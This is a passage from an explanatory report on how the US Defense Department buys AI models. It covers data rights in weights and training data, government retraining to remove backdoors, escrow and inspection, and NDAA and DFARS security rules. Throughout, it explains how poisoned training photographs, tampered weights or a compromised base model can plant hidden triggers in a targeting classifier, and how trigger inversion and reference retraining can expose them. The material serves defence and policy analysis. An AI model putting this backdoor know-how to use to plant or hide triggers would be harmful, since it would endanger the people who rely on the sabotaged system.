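| Commercial licence | The contractor also offers the product to the public | Whatever the licence allows | Only if the licence allows it |

DFARS clause 252.227-7014, *Rights in Other Than Commercial Computer Software* (2025), sets the terms for software, and a companion clause, 252.227-7013, covers technical data. Government-purpose rights last five years unless the parties agree otherwise, and then become unlimited. The five years start when the parties sign the contract, so a contractor that takes three years to develop a model has two years of protection left at delivery.

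Restricted rights would make retraining awkward. They let the government alter a program but run it on only one computer at a time, so training on a cluster of eight machines would need further permission. The government may also let a service contractor diagnose and correct deficiencies in the program, and a backdoor is arguably a deficiency. But it must notify the supplier that it has released the software to that contractor, which would alert a dishonest supplier that someone was examining the software.

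Commercial licences vary more. They can restrict a model to particular programs, users or environments, according to *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026), a Navy officer's study of how the services buy AI. A licence the Navy bought may therefore not let the Army use the model, much less retrain it.

The department can also pay for prototypes through "other transactions", which are agreements outside the FAR. These carry no automatic data rights, so negotiators have to write those rights into each agreement. Money spent this way, even if it covers the entire prototype, doesn't count as government funding when officials later apply the funding test to an ordinary contract.

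The terms above are those of August 2025. The department has since revised this part of the DFARS through its *Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 27*, so a program office should check the current wording. The revision took effect on February 1, 2026, according to the description of a webinar called *Restructured, Streamlined, Ready*, which describes the changes as restructuring, consolidation and plainer language.

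### Where weights and training data fit

Lawyers have not settled which of these rules apply to a trained model. The software clause defines computer software much as instruction 8430.01 does, so it is equally unclear whether weights count as software. The clause also excludes computer databases, meaning collections of recorded data that a computer can process. A set of training photographs fits that exclusion well, and a weights file might fit it too.

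If the photographs are not software, they might be technical data, but that term covers only information "of a scientific or technical nature". *Acquiring Machine-Readable Data*, by Bowne and Holte, two Air Force officers, describes a case in which the Court of Federal Claims rejected the government's claim to rights in a contractor's vendor lists, holding that technical data does not include everything a contractor provides under a contract. Bowne and Holte conclude that the DFARS gives the government no rights to datasets as such, or to data in any particular format or quality. Radar recordings would probably fit the definition of technical data better than news photographs.

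The funding test causes a further problem when a contractor fine-tunes a base model. Each final weight is then

W_final = W_base + ΔW

where ΔW is the change made by fine-tuning. If a company paid for the base model and the government paid for the fine-tuning, both have paid for part of the same number. A weight might start at 0.300 and end at 0.312, so that the government's money bought the 0.012. The Department of Defense tells officials to apply the funding test to the smallest parts of a system that they can practicably separate. It warns that this can produce "Swiss cheese" rights, with holes wherever a component is private. Engineers can separate ΔW by subtraction, but it is useless without the base model.

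National Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence in Defense Contracting* (2026), a law firm's advice to contractors, warns that the government may claim fine-tuned weights as its own development even if the base model was entirely commercial. A company that uses one base model for both commercial and government work also risks a dispute over mixed funding. According to the article, regulations don't clearly resolve either issue.

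*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), part of the annual defense policy act, shows that explicit language is not difficult to draft. Its definition of covered AI technology includes model weights, development methods and the data used in development. But the section is about protecting them from theft and tampering, and gives the government no right to receive them. Until the DFARS is equally explicit, the safest course is for the contract to name the weights and the training data and state the rights in each.

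### Rights to data that nobody ordered

The Department of Defense's guidebook warns that the government's rights are "useless without delivery", even when the government paid for everything. The contract therefore has to list what the contractor will deliver. Otherwise, the government could hold unlimited rights in 100,000 photographs that the contractor doesn't have to hand over.

A deferred ordering clause lets officials ask for some data later, but only data generated under that contract. Photographs that the contractor bought or collected beforehand would not qualify, even if they made up most of the training set. A contractor may also break a promise to deliver, and according to the guidebook, there is no known case in which the Court of Federal Claims ordered one to hand over technical data or software. If the two sides dispute a restriction on the data, the government has to obey it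 until they resolve the dispute, even if the restriction turns out to be unjustified.

By then the photographs may no longer exist. A sample clause by Bowne and Holte would make the contractor keep the data it generates for three years after the contract ends, or another agreed period, but a weapon can stay in service for more than 30 years. Bowne and Holte add that using their sample clauses in an ordinary FAR contract would require special approval.

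The guidebook recommends that officials state which data they need, who will use them, where, when and for what task. For the soldier classifier, the contract could require everything government engineers need to retrain the model at a named laboratory for as long as the model is in service. The law firm Burr & Forman, in *DoD Updates Guidance on Acquisition of Contractor Technical Data*, expects that the department will specify deliveries more clearly.

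### Gaps in the Software Acquisition Pathway

Program offices get little help in writing such a requirement for AI. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (Lugo and Davis, June 2026) examined the Software Acquisition Pathway, the department's main process for buying software. Lugo and Davis took two hypothetical programs through the pathway's planning stage, one for an AI system that recommends targets from images, radar and intercepted signals, and one for conventional software that plans fuel-efficient flights. They rated the direction that the pathway and related guidance gave the program office on five subjects as explicit, partial or absent.

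For the targeting system, the rules gave explicit direction only on testing, and partial direction on data governance, traceability, maintenance over the system's life and human oversight. They directed the office to plan early for data rights, but set no minimum standard for recording where training data came from, checking labels, tracking versions or delivering data in a form ready for retraining. They did not clearly require a record linking each fielded release to its data, weights and software, so after a targeting failure the office might be unable to tell whether the cause was poisoned data or a compromised base model. The rules also did not specify how far performance should fall before the office retrains the model.

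The same rules generally worked for the flight planner, whose weather and airspace data came from established providers. This comparison supports the view that the gaps are specific to AI. But a single analyst made all the judgements, both programs were imaginary, and the study examined no real contracts. Lugo and Davis also compiled their list of documents in November 2025, before the department issued instruction 8430.01, which added requirements for software evidence.

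Guidance that is strongest on testing is weaker where a buyer worried about backdoors needs it most. Lugo and Davis propose a compulsory AI data annex that would set out a program's expectations for its training and test data.

### Retraining step by step

Suppose a contract does require delivery, and a government laboratory wants to retrain the soldier classifier. The contractor hands over the materials listed earlier and its own final weights for comparison. Engineers check the files against the signed hashes and immediately try a short training run, because missing files are easier to get while the contractor is still waiting for payment.

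Next, they check the labels by relabelling a random sample and by using a trusted classifier. They also read the training code, because a script could add a patch or change a label as it loads each photograph, leaving the stored files clean. They look for components of the architecture that have no obvious purpose.

The laboratory may want to add its own photographs. Courtney warns that retraining can fail when the services label or store their data differently, so someone may first have to convert the labels. Extra photographs can make the model more accurate, but they do little to dilute any poisoned data.

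The engineers then train the model on computers with no internet connection, using software they obtained independently of the contractor. They draw their own random starting weights, which also defeats the cryptographic backdoor described earlier in which an attacker tampers only with the random numbers. They compress and compile the finished model in the same environment to avoid using the contractor's compiler.

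Finally, the engineers compare their model's performance with that of the contractor's model, since the weights will differ even if everyone was honest. They might train five copies from different random starts to see how much the results normally vary. If the copies score between 96.6 and 97.2 percent and the contractor's model scores 97.0, the delivered materials are probably complete. If it scores 99 percent, the contractor may have used photographs that it did not hand over, or the engineers may have made a mistake.

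Similar scores don't rule out a backdoor in the contractor's weights, because the test photographs probably don't include the trigger. But the five copies also give the laboratory reference models with the same design, which a buyer seldom has. If trigger inversion needs to cover about 900 pixels to make each of the five copies classify soldiers as civilians, but only 40 in the contractor's model, somebody has probably altered the contractor's weights. If 40 pixels are enough in all six models, the cause is more likely to be something they share, such as the photographs, the base model or the architecture. That cause could be sabotage or a natural trojan.

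### What retraining cures

| Where the backdoor came from | Retraining on top of the supplied base model | Training everything from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Edits to the contractor's final weights | Gone | Gone |
| Tampering on the contractor's training computers | Gone, if the data and code are clean | Gone, if the data and code are clean |
| Poisoned photographs still in the training set | Returns | Returns |
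| The base model | May remain | Gone |
| The architecture | Remains | Remains |

Retraining by the government fully protects against a backdoor edited into the contractor's weights, because the government's model never uses those weights. It also protects against an intruder on the contractor's training servers, unless the intruder has tampered with the files that the contractor delivers.

Retraining by the government does not protect against poisoned data that pass the checks. An honest government engineer who trains a model on the 200 planted photographs will still create the backdoor.

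Engineers can replace a suspect base model without training everything from scratch. If the contractor trained a small classifier on top of a downloaded encoder, engineers can retrain that classifier on an encoder from another source. This works only if the two encoders have separate origins, and the new model may be less accurate.

Retraining also gives government staff a chance to tamper with the model. A laboratory that retrains models for many programs would be a particularly attractive target for spies, so it needs the same logs and access controls it expects of contractors.

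### Feasibility and cost

Retraining a small image classifier is well within the reach of a government program, since TrojAI's test team built more than 19,000 models, many of them small. Bowne and Holte estimate that preparing data takes nearly 80 percent of development time when the data do not arrive ready for use. If a contractor spent ten months on a model, about eight may have gone into preparing photographs. A laboratory that receives the finished set would have about two months of work to repeat, plus its own checks. Relabelling all 100,000 photographs at ten seconds each would take one person about 280 hours, or seven working weeks.

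Reliable figures for total cost and staffing are harder to find. Courtney acknowledges that he does not estimate the cost of his proposals, which include a shared data store to support retraining. Lugo and Davis do not estimate the cost of retraining either.

A rough calculation does show how quickly the computing cost grows. Training a language model takes about

6 × N × D

arithmetic operations, where N is the number of weights and D the number of tokens in the training text. For 13 billion weights and 260 billion tokens, that is about 2 × 10^22 operations. If a chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second and rents for $3 an hour, the run takes about 14,000 chip-hours and costs about $42,000. A model with 50 times as many weights and 50 times as much text needs 2,500 times the computation. That would cost about $106 million and occupy 10,000 chips for nearly five months. The chip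 speed and price are assumptions, and the total leaves out staff, data and failed runs. Models that use only some of their weights for each token would cost less.

Retraining a large commercial model poses problems besides cost. The vendor would have to reveal data and methods that may be worth far more than the contract, and it might not have the right to pass on all of the data. There is also too little time for a five-month training run. Courtney reports that a January 2026 memorandum from the defense secretary calls for the latest models to be ready for use within 30 days of their public release.

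The government will therefore usually have to settle for fine-tuning a commercial language model, which leaves the base model in place, along with any backdoor built to survive further training.

### Objections from vendors

Vendors have good reasons to resist handing over training data and settings. Doing so would expose far more of their trade secrets than the bill of materials that companies objected to giving the Army. According to the National Law Review, disputes over data rights can become "existential" for companies that reuse models or training methods across customers. A contractor may also have licensed photographs under terms that forbid sharing them.

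Buying the training data may raise the price of an AI system. In *How Gov't AI Protections May Affect Contractors' Data Rights*, Evans and Conroy (2024) discussed a draft bill that would have required federal budgets to include the cost of datasets for training government AI. They thought the bill could lead contractors to add that cost to the price of their systems.

Some companies may not bid if the government demands broad rights to their models. Courtney proposes a standard clause that would let every part of the Department of Defense use, modify and redeploy a model, and expects the clause to narrow the pool of vendors. By law, officials also cannot require a bidder to give up more than the standard rights as a condition of winning a contract. The department considers a demand for government-purpose rights in an entire system unwarranted in most cases.

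Delivering the training set to the government also creates a security risk. According to the guidebook, adversaries often target government systems to steal or secretly corrupt contractors' data, and delivery puts a second copy of the training set on those systems.

### The government's case

The government's strongest argument for broader data rights is that it may need to investigate or repair a model without the supplier's help. According to the guidebook, the department may need broader rights to source code to deal with cyber vulnerabilities or supply-chain risks, even if it did not pay for the code's development. The same reasoning applies to training data, which would contain much of the evidence of poisoning. Bowne and Holte argue that the government should have unlimited or government-purpose rights in a model that a contractor trains on the government's own data.

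Officials also want to avoid depending on one firm. If only the original contractor can update a model, the contractor can charge more and has less reason to improve it.

A dispute with Anthropic showed how hard it can be to replace a supplier. In February 2026, the Trump administration designated the company a supply-chain risk and barred it from federal contracts. Anthropic had refused to loosen restrictions on using its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons (Toh and Mullins, 2026, *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*). In September, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that a fast-tracked migration was nearly complete. In late October, Toh and Mullins wrote that it was still unclear whether the Defense Department had found an adequate replacement.

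That dispute was about how the military could use the models, not about sabotage. Rights to the training data would probably not have helped much, because the department could not quickly have retrained a model of that size. For large commercial models, being able to switch suppliers is a more practical safeguard. The government has a much stronger case for demanding the training data for a small targeting classifier, particularly if it paid for the classifier or supplied the photographs.

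### Escrow, outside laboratories and inspection

Under an escrow agreement, the contractor deposits its materials with an independent agent, who releases them to the government at an agreed time or after an agreed event. The Department of Defense gives the examples of release after ten years and release if the company goes out of business. The contractor keeps its secrets until then, and the agent charges a fee.

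A buyer worried about backdoors should add credible evidence of tampering to the list of events that release the deposit. Otherwise, a solvent contractor under suspicion could keep it sealed. The deposit might also be incomplete, and nobody would know until they opened it in an emergency. Retraining the model once from the deposited files, before the agent seals them, would reveal most omissions.

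The government can instead agree now on a price for an option to buy the data later. This works best while several companies are still competing for the contract. According to the guidebook, an option the government could use immediately may cost more than ordering the data, because the contractor cannot predict its future income. A later start date for the option may lower the price, but the contract would still have to require the contractor to keep the data until then.

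An outside laboratory could also retrain the model and give the government only the new weights. The software clause already allows support contractors to see restricted software if they have no ties to the supplier or its direct competitors. But it gives them access only to advise on and oversee a program, and it forbids reverse engineering, so retraining would probably need a separately negotiated licence. The laboratory would also have to be as secure as the government's own.

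Inspection at the contractor's premises discloses the least because inspectors can relabel a sample of photographs, read the code and watch a training run without taking copies. However, the government must still trust the contractor's computers, and the run inspectors watch may not be the one that produced the delivered weights.

The inspectors could avoid both problems by bringing a government computer, training the model on it at the contractor's site, and wiping everything except the finished weights before leaving. This is practical for a small classifier. But if somebody discovers a planted patch two years later, the government will need the photographs again, so the contract should require the contractor to keep them and let the inspectors return.

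## What US defense rules ask of suppliers

A program office can negotiate for training data, logs and inspections, but a contractor may refuse or charge more for them. A rule that bound every contractor would leave less to negotiate. The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026, which became law on December 18, 2025, orders the Department of Defense to write such rules. The act calls for security measures that should make tampering harder, but it does not require suppliers to prove that a model has no backdoor, which no supplier could do.

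### Sections 1512 and 1513

Section 1512 gave the department 180 days to adopt a security policy for all its AI systems. The policy must address model tampering and supply-chain attacks, and set standards for testing, auditing and monitoring that protect systems against "corruption and unauthorized manipulation", according to the text in the AGORA database of AI laws (*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512*, 2025). A planted trigger plainly fits that description, though the section never uses the word "backdoor". The department also had to report to Congress by August 31, 2026, on its current practices and the gaps in them.

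Section 1512 binds only the department, but Congress extended the duty to suppliers in section 1513. The department must develop a security framework that covers risks including insider threats, data poisoning and adversarial tampering. It must then amend its acquisition rules, the DFARS, "or take other similar action", so that contractors must follow the framework.

The material contractors must protect includes a model's weights, the data used in its development, and the software that evaluates whether it is trustworthy. Protecting that software is sensible because an attacker who could alter a backdoor scanner would not need to hide the backdoor from it.

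The definition of who must comply is narrower, covering companies that have an agreement with the department to develop, deploy, store or host AI. A labelling subcontractor or the maker of a freely downloaded base model usually has no such agreement, so the department would have to make its main contractors pass the requirements down. Even then, the requirements would not bind an outsider who plants pictures on a website.

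It is also unclear which models would get the strictest protection. The framework must prioritize the "most highly capable" systems, which suggests large language models, but it must also match security to the harm that theft or tampering could do. By that second standard, a small classifier that picks targets may need more protection than a far more capable model that drafts emails.

The act set these deadlines:

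| Duty | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Department-wide AI security policy (section 1512) | June 16, 2026 |
| Update to Congress on the framework for suppliers (section 1513) | June 16, 2026 |
| Report on the department's AI security (section 1512) | August 31, 2026 |
| The framework for suppliers and the contract rules (section 1513) | None |
| Standard method for assessing AI models (section 1533) | June 1, 2027 |
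| Assessments of major AI systems (section 1533) | January 1, 2028 |

As of early December 2026, the department does not appear to have published the policy, the report or a contract clause under section 1513. It may still have met the first three deadlines, because the act requires it to send the report and the update to congressional committees, not to publish them.

Section 1513 sets no date for the contract clause, according to *CMMC for AI?* by the law firm Crowell & Moring, so the clause is not overdue. *FY 2026 NDAA*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, estimates that turning such provisions into regulations can take two to four years or longer. On that schedule, the clause would arrive between late 2027 and late 2029, or later. Until then, a program office that buys a model has to write its own terms.

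Section 1533 may help sooner. It creates a team to develop a standard way of assessing the department's AI models, including their testing and security. But Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) point out in *The NDAA* that the act requires assessments only of "major" systems, those with at least 500 users in the department each year. A targeting model with 40 trained operators would fall below that threshold. Basumallik and colleagues suggest that Congress ask how the department will assess systems with few users, since some may be among the most powerful and consequential.

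### The suspended certification

Section 1513 requires the department to build its framework on existing programs as far as feasible, and it names one, the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which checks whether contractors protect sensitive government information on their networks. In Phase I, contractors mostly assess themselves. Phase II would have required many of them to pass an outside assessment starting on November 10, 2026.

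On July 13, the department suspended Phase II. In a notice under its other name, the Department of War (2026) said Phase I would stay in place while it reviewed the whole program. It wanted to field new equipment faster and make it easier for small and non-traditional companies to compete. Michael Duffey, the under secretary for acquisition, said the decision would remove "paralyzing costs" while maintaining a strict security baseline. Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* that the department was still working through industry comments in September.

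The suspension does not change section 1513, and the department can still write an AI framework, but it will have to do so while the program that the framework was supposed to extend is under review. Losing outside assessments could also make sabotage easier. An assessor might notice that 30 employees can overwrite a model's final weights and that nobody logs the changes, problems that a careless contractor may miss and a dishonest one will not report.

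Yet the department's concern about cost is reasonable. A company of ten people may have the best classifier for a particular sensor and be unable to afford a lengthy assessment. Certification would also do nothing about a backdoor in a downloaded base model, because securing the network doesn't remove sabotage already in the model.

### What the department's guidance says about backdoors

The Department of Defense's *DoD Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025) gives the clearest official description of the threat. It describes an attacker who changes training data or labels to embed a weakness that "may not be easily detectable", and later activates it with inputs containing a backdoor trigger. According to the guide, offices risk exposure to backdoors if they don't assess the security of algorithms and training data. The guide also lists poisoned datasets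 and compromised commercial products among the risks of buying AI.

A good test score alone would not satisfy the guide. Before a military system can operate, an authorizing official has to accept its security risks. A model does not need a separate authorization, but the official should receive evidence about it, including:

- who supplied it
- how its developers trained it
- the results of security scans
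- the results of security tests

The guide also calls for a software bill of materials, model integrity checks and code review, and it lists provenance among its recommended controls for AI models. A contractor who supplied only an accuracy figure would omit most of this documentation.

A complete file could still describe a backdoored model. The guide does not require anyone to search for a trigger, and it sets no standard for how well a search should work. The scans it describes in most detail check for known software flaws on public lists, which will not include a backdoor in one contractor's weights. The guide also directs teams to a department catalogue of AI scanning tools but does not specify what those tools must detect.

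Its main defence against poisoning is prevention. Offices should identify trustworthy suppliers, secure the computers used for training, and monitor training to make sure the model learns from the correct data. These steps would stop an intruder from adding photographs to a finished collection, but they would not reveal poisoned photographs already in the collection when the contractor bought it.

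The guide adds that testing in a realistic, contested environment is needed to make sure these threats are under control. This testing could reveal more than a random sample of photographs, because a mock enemy can try to deceive the model. It would still expose a hidden trigger only if the mock enemy happened to display it, so the mock enemy should use real enemy uniforms and markings.

The department's guidebook on developmental testing of AI-enabled systems also warns that a very accurate model can be useless. A program office that accepted a model on accuracy alone would be ignoring advice in both documents.

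This guidance is still only advice. The Department of Defense lets its components choose how to carry out the security process, and the tailoring guide does not apply to systems already in operation. The guide says there is "no one-size-fits-all answer" to how much evidence is enough. If a problem remains unsolved, the authorizing official can refuse to authorize the system, or can document the risk and let it operate.

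Two of the guide's methods for saving time could spread mistakes. Adding a model to an approved system will typically not require a new authorization, although staff still have to assess the model. Offices can also reuse one another's evidence instead of repeating tests. If the first office missed a backdoor and nine others relied on its evidence, all ten would field the sabotaged model. An office that reuses evidence could at least run a different scanner on the model.

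### The January 2026 strategy

Three weeks after the fiscal 2026 act became law, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memorandum with different priorities, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026). It sets a goal of deploying the latest commercial models within 30 days of public release and makes this "a primary procurement criterion". The strategy lists authorizations, testing and certification among the "blockers" that slow the military down. It also creates a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute.

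The board cannot waive sections 1512 and 1513, because they are statutes. But it could excuse a program from steps required only by department policy, which include most of the detailed security process. Until the department writes the contract clause, section 1513 gives a program office no specific requirement to enforce against a supplier.

According to the strategy, military AI is a race, and moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment". Delivering a tank detector a year late does harm even if nobody sabotages it, because soldiers spend that year with an older model that misses more tanks. Speed also offers some protection against sabotage, because an attacker who spent two years getting a backdoor into one model loses it if the military switches to an unrelated model every few months. The strategy also calls for systems built so that another company can replace a component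 without the main contractor's help, which would make it much easier to remove a suspect model.

Section 1513 requires the department to weigh the drawbacks of slowing AI down against the benefit of reducing security risks. Basumallik and colleagues think the strategy shows that the department is likely to favor speed over security. They urge Congress to check that the department weighs the two rigorously and takes tampering seriously. They also mention a June 2026 presidential memorandum that ordered a review of procurement to bring in advanced models from several vendors quickly.

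Frequent updates also create security risks. Each new version has new weights, so the old scan results no longer apply, and a saboteur gets another chance to tamper with the model. Delay is also easier to measure than sabotage. The strategy requires monthly reports on how fast its main projects deploy AI, and a dormant backdoor would not affect those figures.

A simple calculation shows what the weighing involves. Let p be the chance that a model has a usable backdoor, d the chance that a check finds it, L the harm the backdoor would do, and C the cost of the delay. Leaving false alarms aside, the check is worth the wait if

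p × d × L > C

If one model in 1,000 has a backdoor and the check catches half of them, the check is worth the delay only if a backdoor would do more than 2,000 times as much harm as the delay. A backdoor in an assistant that schedules meetings would probably not do that much harm, but one in a missile-defence system might. Nobody has a good estimate of how likely a model is to have a backdoor, so officials could justify almost any decision by choosing a convenient number. They would find it harder to justify skipping a hash check, which causes almost no delay.

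The department has meanwhile issued other instructions on buying AI. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that the department's head of contracting policy sent acquisition leaders a memo in October 2026 supporting presidential directives on "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". Those directives concern the answers a model gives openly, which a buyer can examine by asking it questions, but a hidden trigger is much harder to find that way.

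### Models from named foreign developers

Section 1532 of the fiscal 2026 act also prohibits the department from using or acquiring AI from the Chinese company DeepSeek and the investment firm High Flyer, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). The ban extends to AI from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The defense secretary can grant waivers case by case, for research and evaluation or for work such as counterterrorism.

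The ban removes the most obvious route for sabotage, in which a hostile government orders a company under its control to plant a backdoor. The research exception is also useful because it lets government laboratories examine foreign models for triggers.

The ban's weakness is that a product's label may not reveal its origins. Cursor's Composer 2, for example, is a US product built on Kimi K2.5, a base model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Whether or not the ban covers such products, the department cannot apply it without knowing which base model a contractor used. An AI bill of materials would include that information, but the Army dropped its request for one. Instruction 8430.01 requires provenance evidence for software but may not cover model weights.

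A ban on foreign companies also does not keep out foreign data. A Russian intelligence officer can put poisoned documents on a website that an American developer later copies. Another provision, section 6601, addresses this risk more directly by requiring the National Security Agency to develop guidance on defending AI against theft or sabotage by hostile states, including through weaknesses in the supply chain. Lawfare reports that the agency's AI Security Center will develop the guidance. It will be useful to contractors who want to protect their models, but section 6601 does not make it a contract requirement.

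### Bills before Congress

In October 2026, Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand proposed the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, which would require AI companies to tell the Defense Department about sabotage (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). The bill would apply to companies that have AI deals with the department worth at least $100 million. They would have to report who can access their weights and training, and whether anyone has sabotaged their data or models or accessed them without authorization. At least every 90 days, they would have to certify that this information was still accurate.

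The bill would give a company 72 hours to report a national security incident, such as the theft of model weights, and seven days to report a serious weakness in a model. Both periods would start only when the company discovered the problem or recognised its importance. If an employee planted a backdoor in 2027 and nobody noticed until 2030, the company could still report it on time in 2030. A start-up with a $5 million contract for a targeting classifier would not have to report.

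Still, if the department later learned that a foreign service had recruited an engineer, it could use the list of people with access to quickly find out which models that engineer was able to change. Gillibrand told Vincent that the Pentagon was moving toward deploying powerful AI "without commonsense guardrails". Banks emphasised insider threats and the theft of American technology.

The defense authorization act for fiscal 2027 could add further rules. The House passed its version 216 to 212 in July 2026 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). By mid-October the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved its own version (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). The two chambers still had to agree on a final text, so the provisions below are all proposals.

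The most relevant provision would create a department-wide program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. A May 2026 subcommittee draft in the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* defines a vulnerability as an exploitable weakness that could, among other things, cause "unauthorized or unintended behavior". This definition suits the problem because it does not depend on motive. A tester who found that a striped square made the classifier label soldiers as civilians could report it without first working out whether the cause was a saboteur or a natural trojan.

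The draft would bar the department from retaliating against anyone who reports in good faith, including employees of subcontractors at any level. If a worker at a labelling firm reported suspicious instructions, the department could not penalise the firm's contract because of the report. The protection would not stop the firm from firing the worker. For the most serious problems, the department would have to confirm that any fixes were in place before it continued to use the system. Confirming that a backdoor was gone would be difficult unless investigators had found its trigger.

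Section 1512 of the same draft, which is unrelated to the enacted section 1512, would also set up a framework for bringing new models onto the department's AI platforms quickly. The framework would cover security too, so its effect on sabotage would depend on which checks the department kept.

Right-to-repair provisions in both chambers' bills would also strengthen the government's data rights by making government-purpose rights the default, as *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) explains. That could make it easier to hire another firm to repair or retrain a model, if the final wording covers weights and training data. The Senate's version is narrower and does not address how the rights would apply to commercial suppliers and subcontractors, who may hold the photographs.
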